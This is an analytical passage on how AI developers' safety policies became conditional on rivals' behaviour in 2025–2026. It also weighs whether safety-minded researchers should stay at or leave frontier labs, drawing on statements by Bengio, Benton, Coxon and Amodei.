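In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strongest part of its original safety policy. GovAI describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Purnell reports in *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it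 believed it lacked a significant lead.

Anthropic gives its full reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It has committed to following the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

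In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

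Under OpenAI's clause, a careless rival could lead the company to lower its standards, but an unusually careful one gives it no reason to raise them. Anthropic's conditional commitments instead reward rivals that adopt strong precautions. These commitments may have no effect, however, if every lab makes the same offer and waits for proof that the others have gone first.

The conditions are also hard to check. Outsiders can't see a rival's unreleased models and may not know how well its internal safeguards work. A condition about having a "significant lead" has the same problems as measuring catch-up times from release dates. By public measures, Anthropic had no significant lead in November, yet it delayed pretraining. Either it thought its internal models were further ahead than those measures showed, or it did more than its policy required.

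Better information about safety could therefore make conditional commitments more effective. Amodei wants labs to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. If such evaluators confirmed that several labs were following the same precautions, each lab would have less reason to fear it was acting alone. The evaluators would not need to reveal training methods, so this openness needn't help rivals build more capable models.

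### Whether safety-minded people should work at a leading lab

In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal urging staff who prioritise safety to leave frontier labs. He argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, must beat a less responsible competitor, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. Bengio has an interest in the appeal because LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, wants to recruit such people.

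Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement that neither company is acting responsibly.

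Bengio grants that there are reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes taking a job that depends on such access, helping to design Claude's character. In his November essay, Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can lower the risk from the whole industry by publishing safety methods and showing that responsible practices are possible, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

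Part of the disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe its approaches can solve the problem, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if those approaches can't. Evidence about flows between labs can't settle how hard the problem is, but it is relevant to the rest of the disagreement.

A safety researcher could improve one company's models but would have little influence on other labs if little spread between them. When a lot spreads, the researcher's methods may reach every lab, but so may the capabilities that the same company develops, so a high rate of spillover isn't enough reason to stay at a lab. The case for staying is strongest for work that rivals will want to copy, that is hard to do without frontier models, and that doesn't make those models much more capable. Rivals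 wanted to copy training on human feedback, but it also made models much more capable.

The effect of a researcher's departure depends partly on who can replace them and where they go. Anthropic has been hiring far more researchers than it loses, so a single departure probably won't slow it much, though it could lose someone who would have argued for caution. Coxon's earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic gave a direct competitor the benefit of his pretraining experience. Benton's move to METR gives an outside evaluator someone who knows how a lab's safety team works, which could help it judge whether several labs are keeping their commitments.
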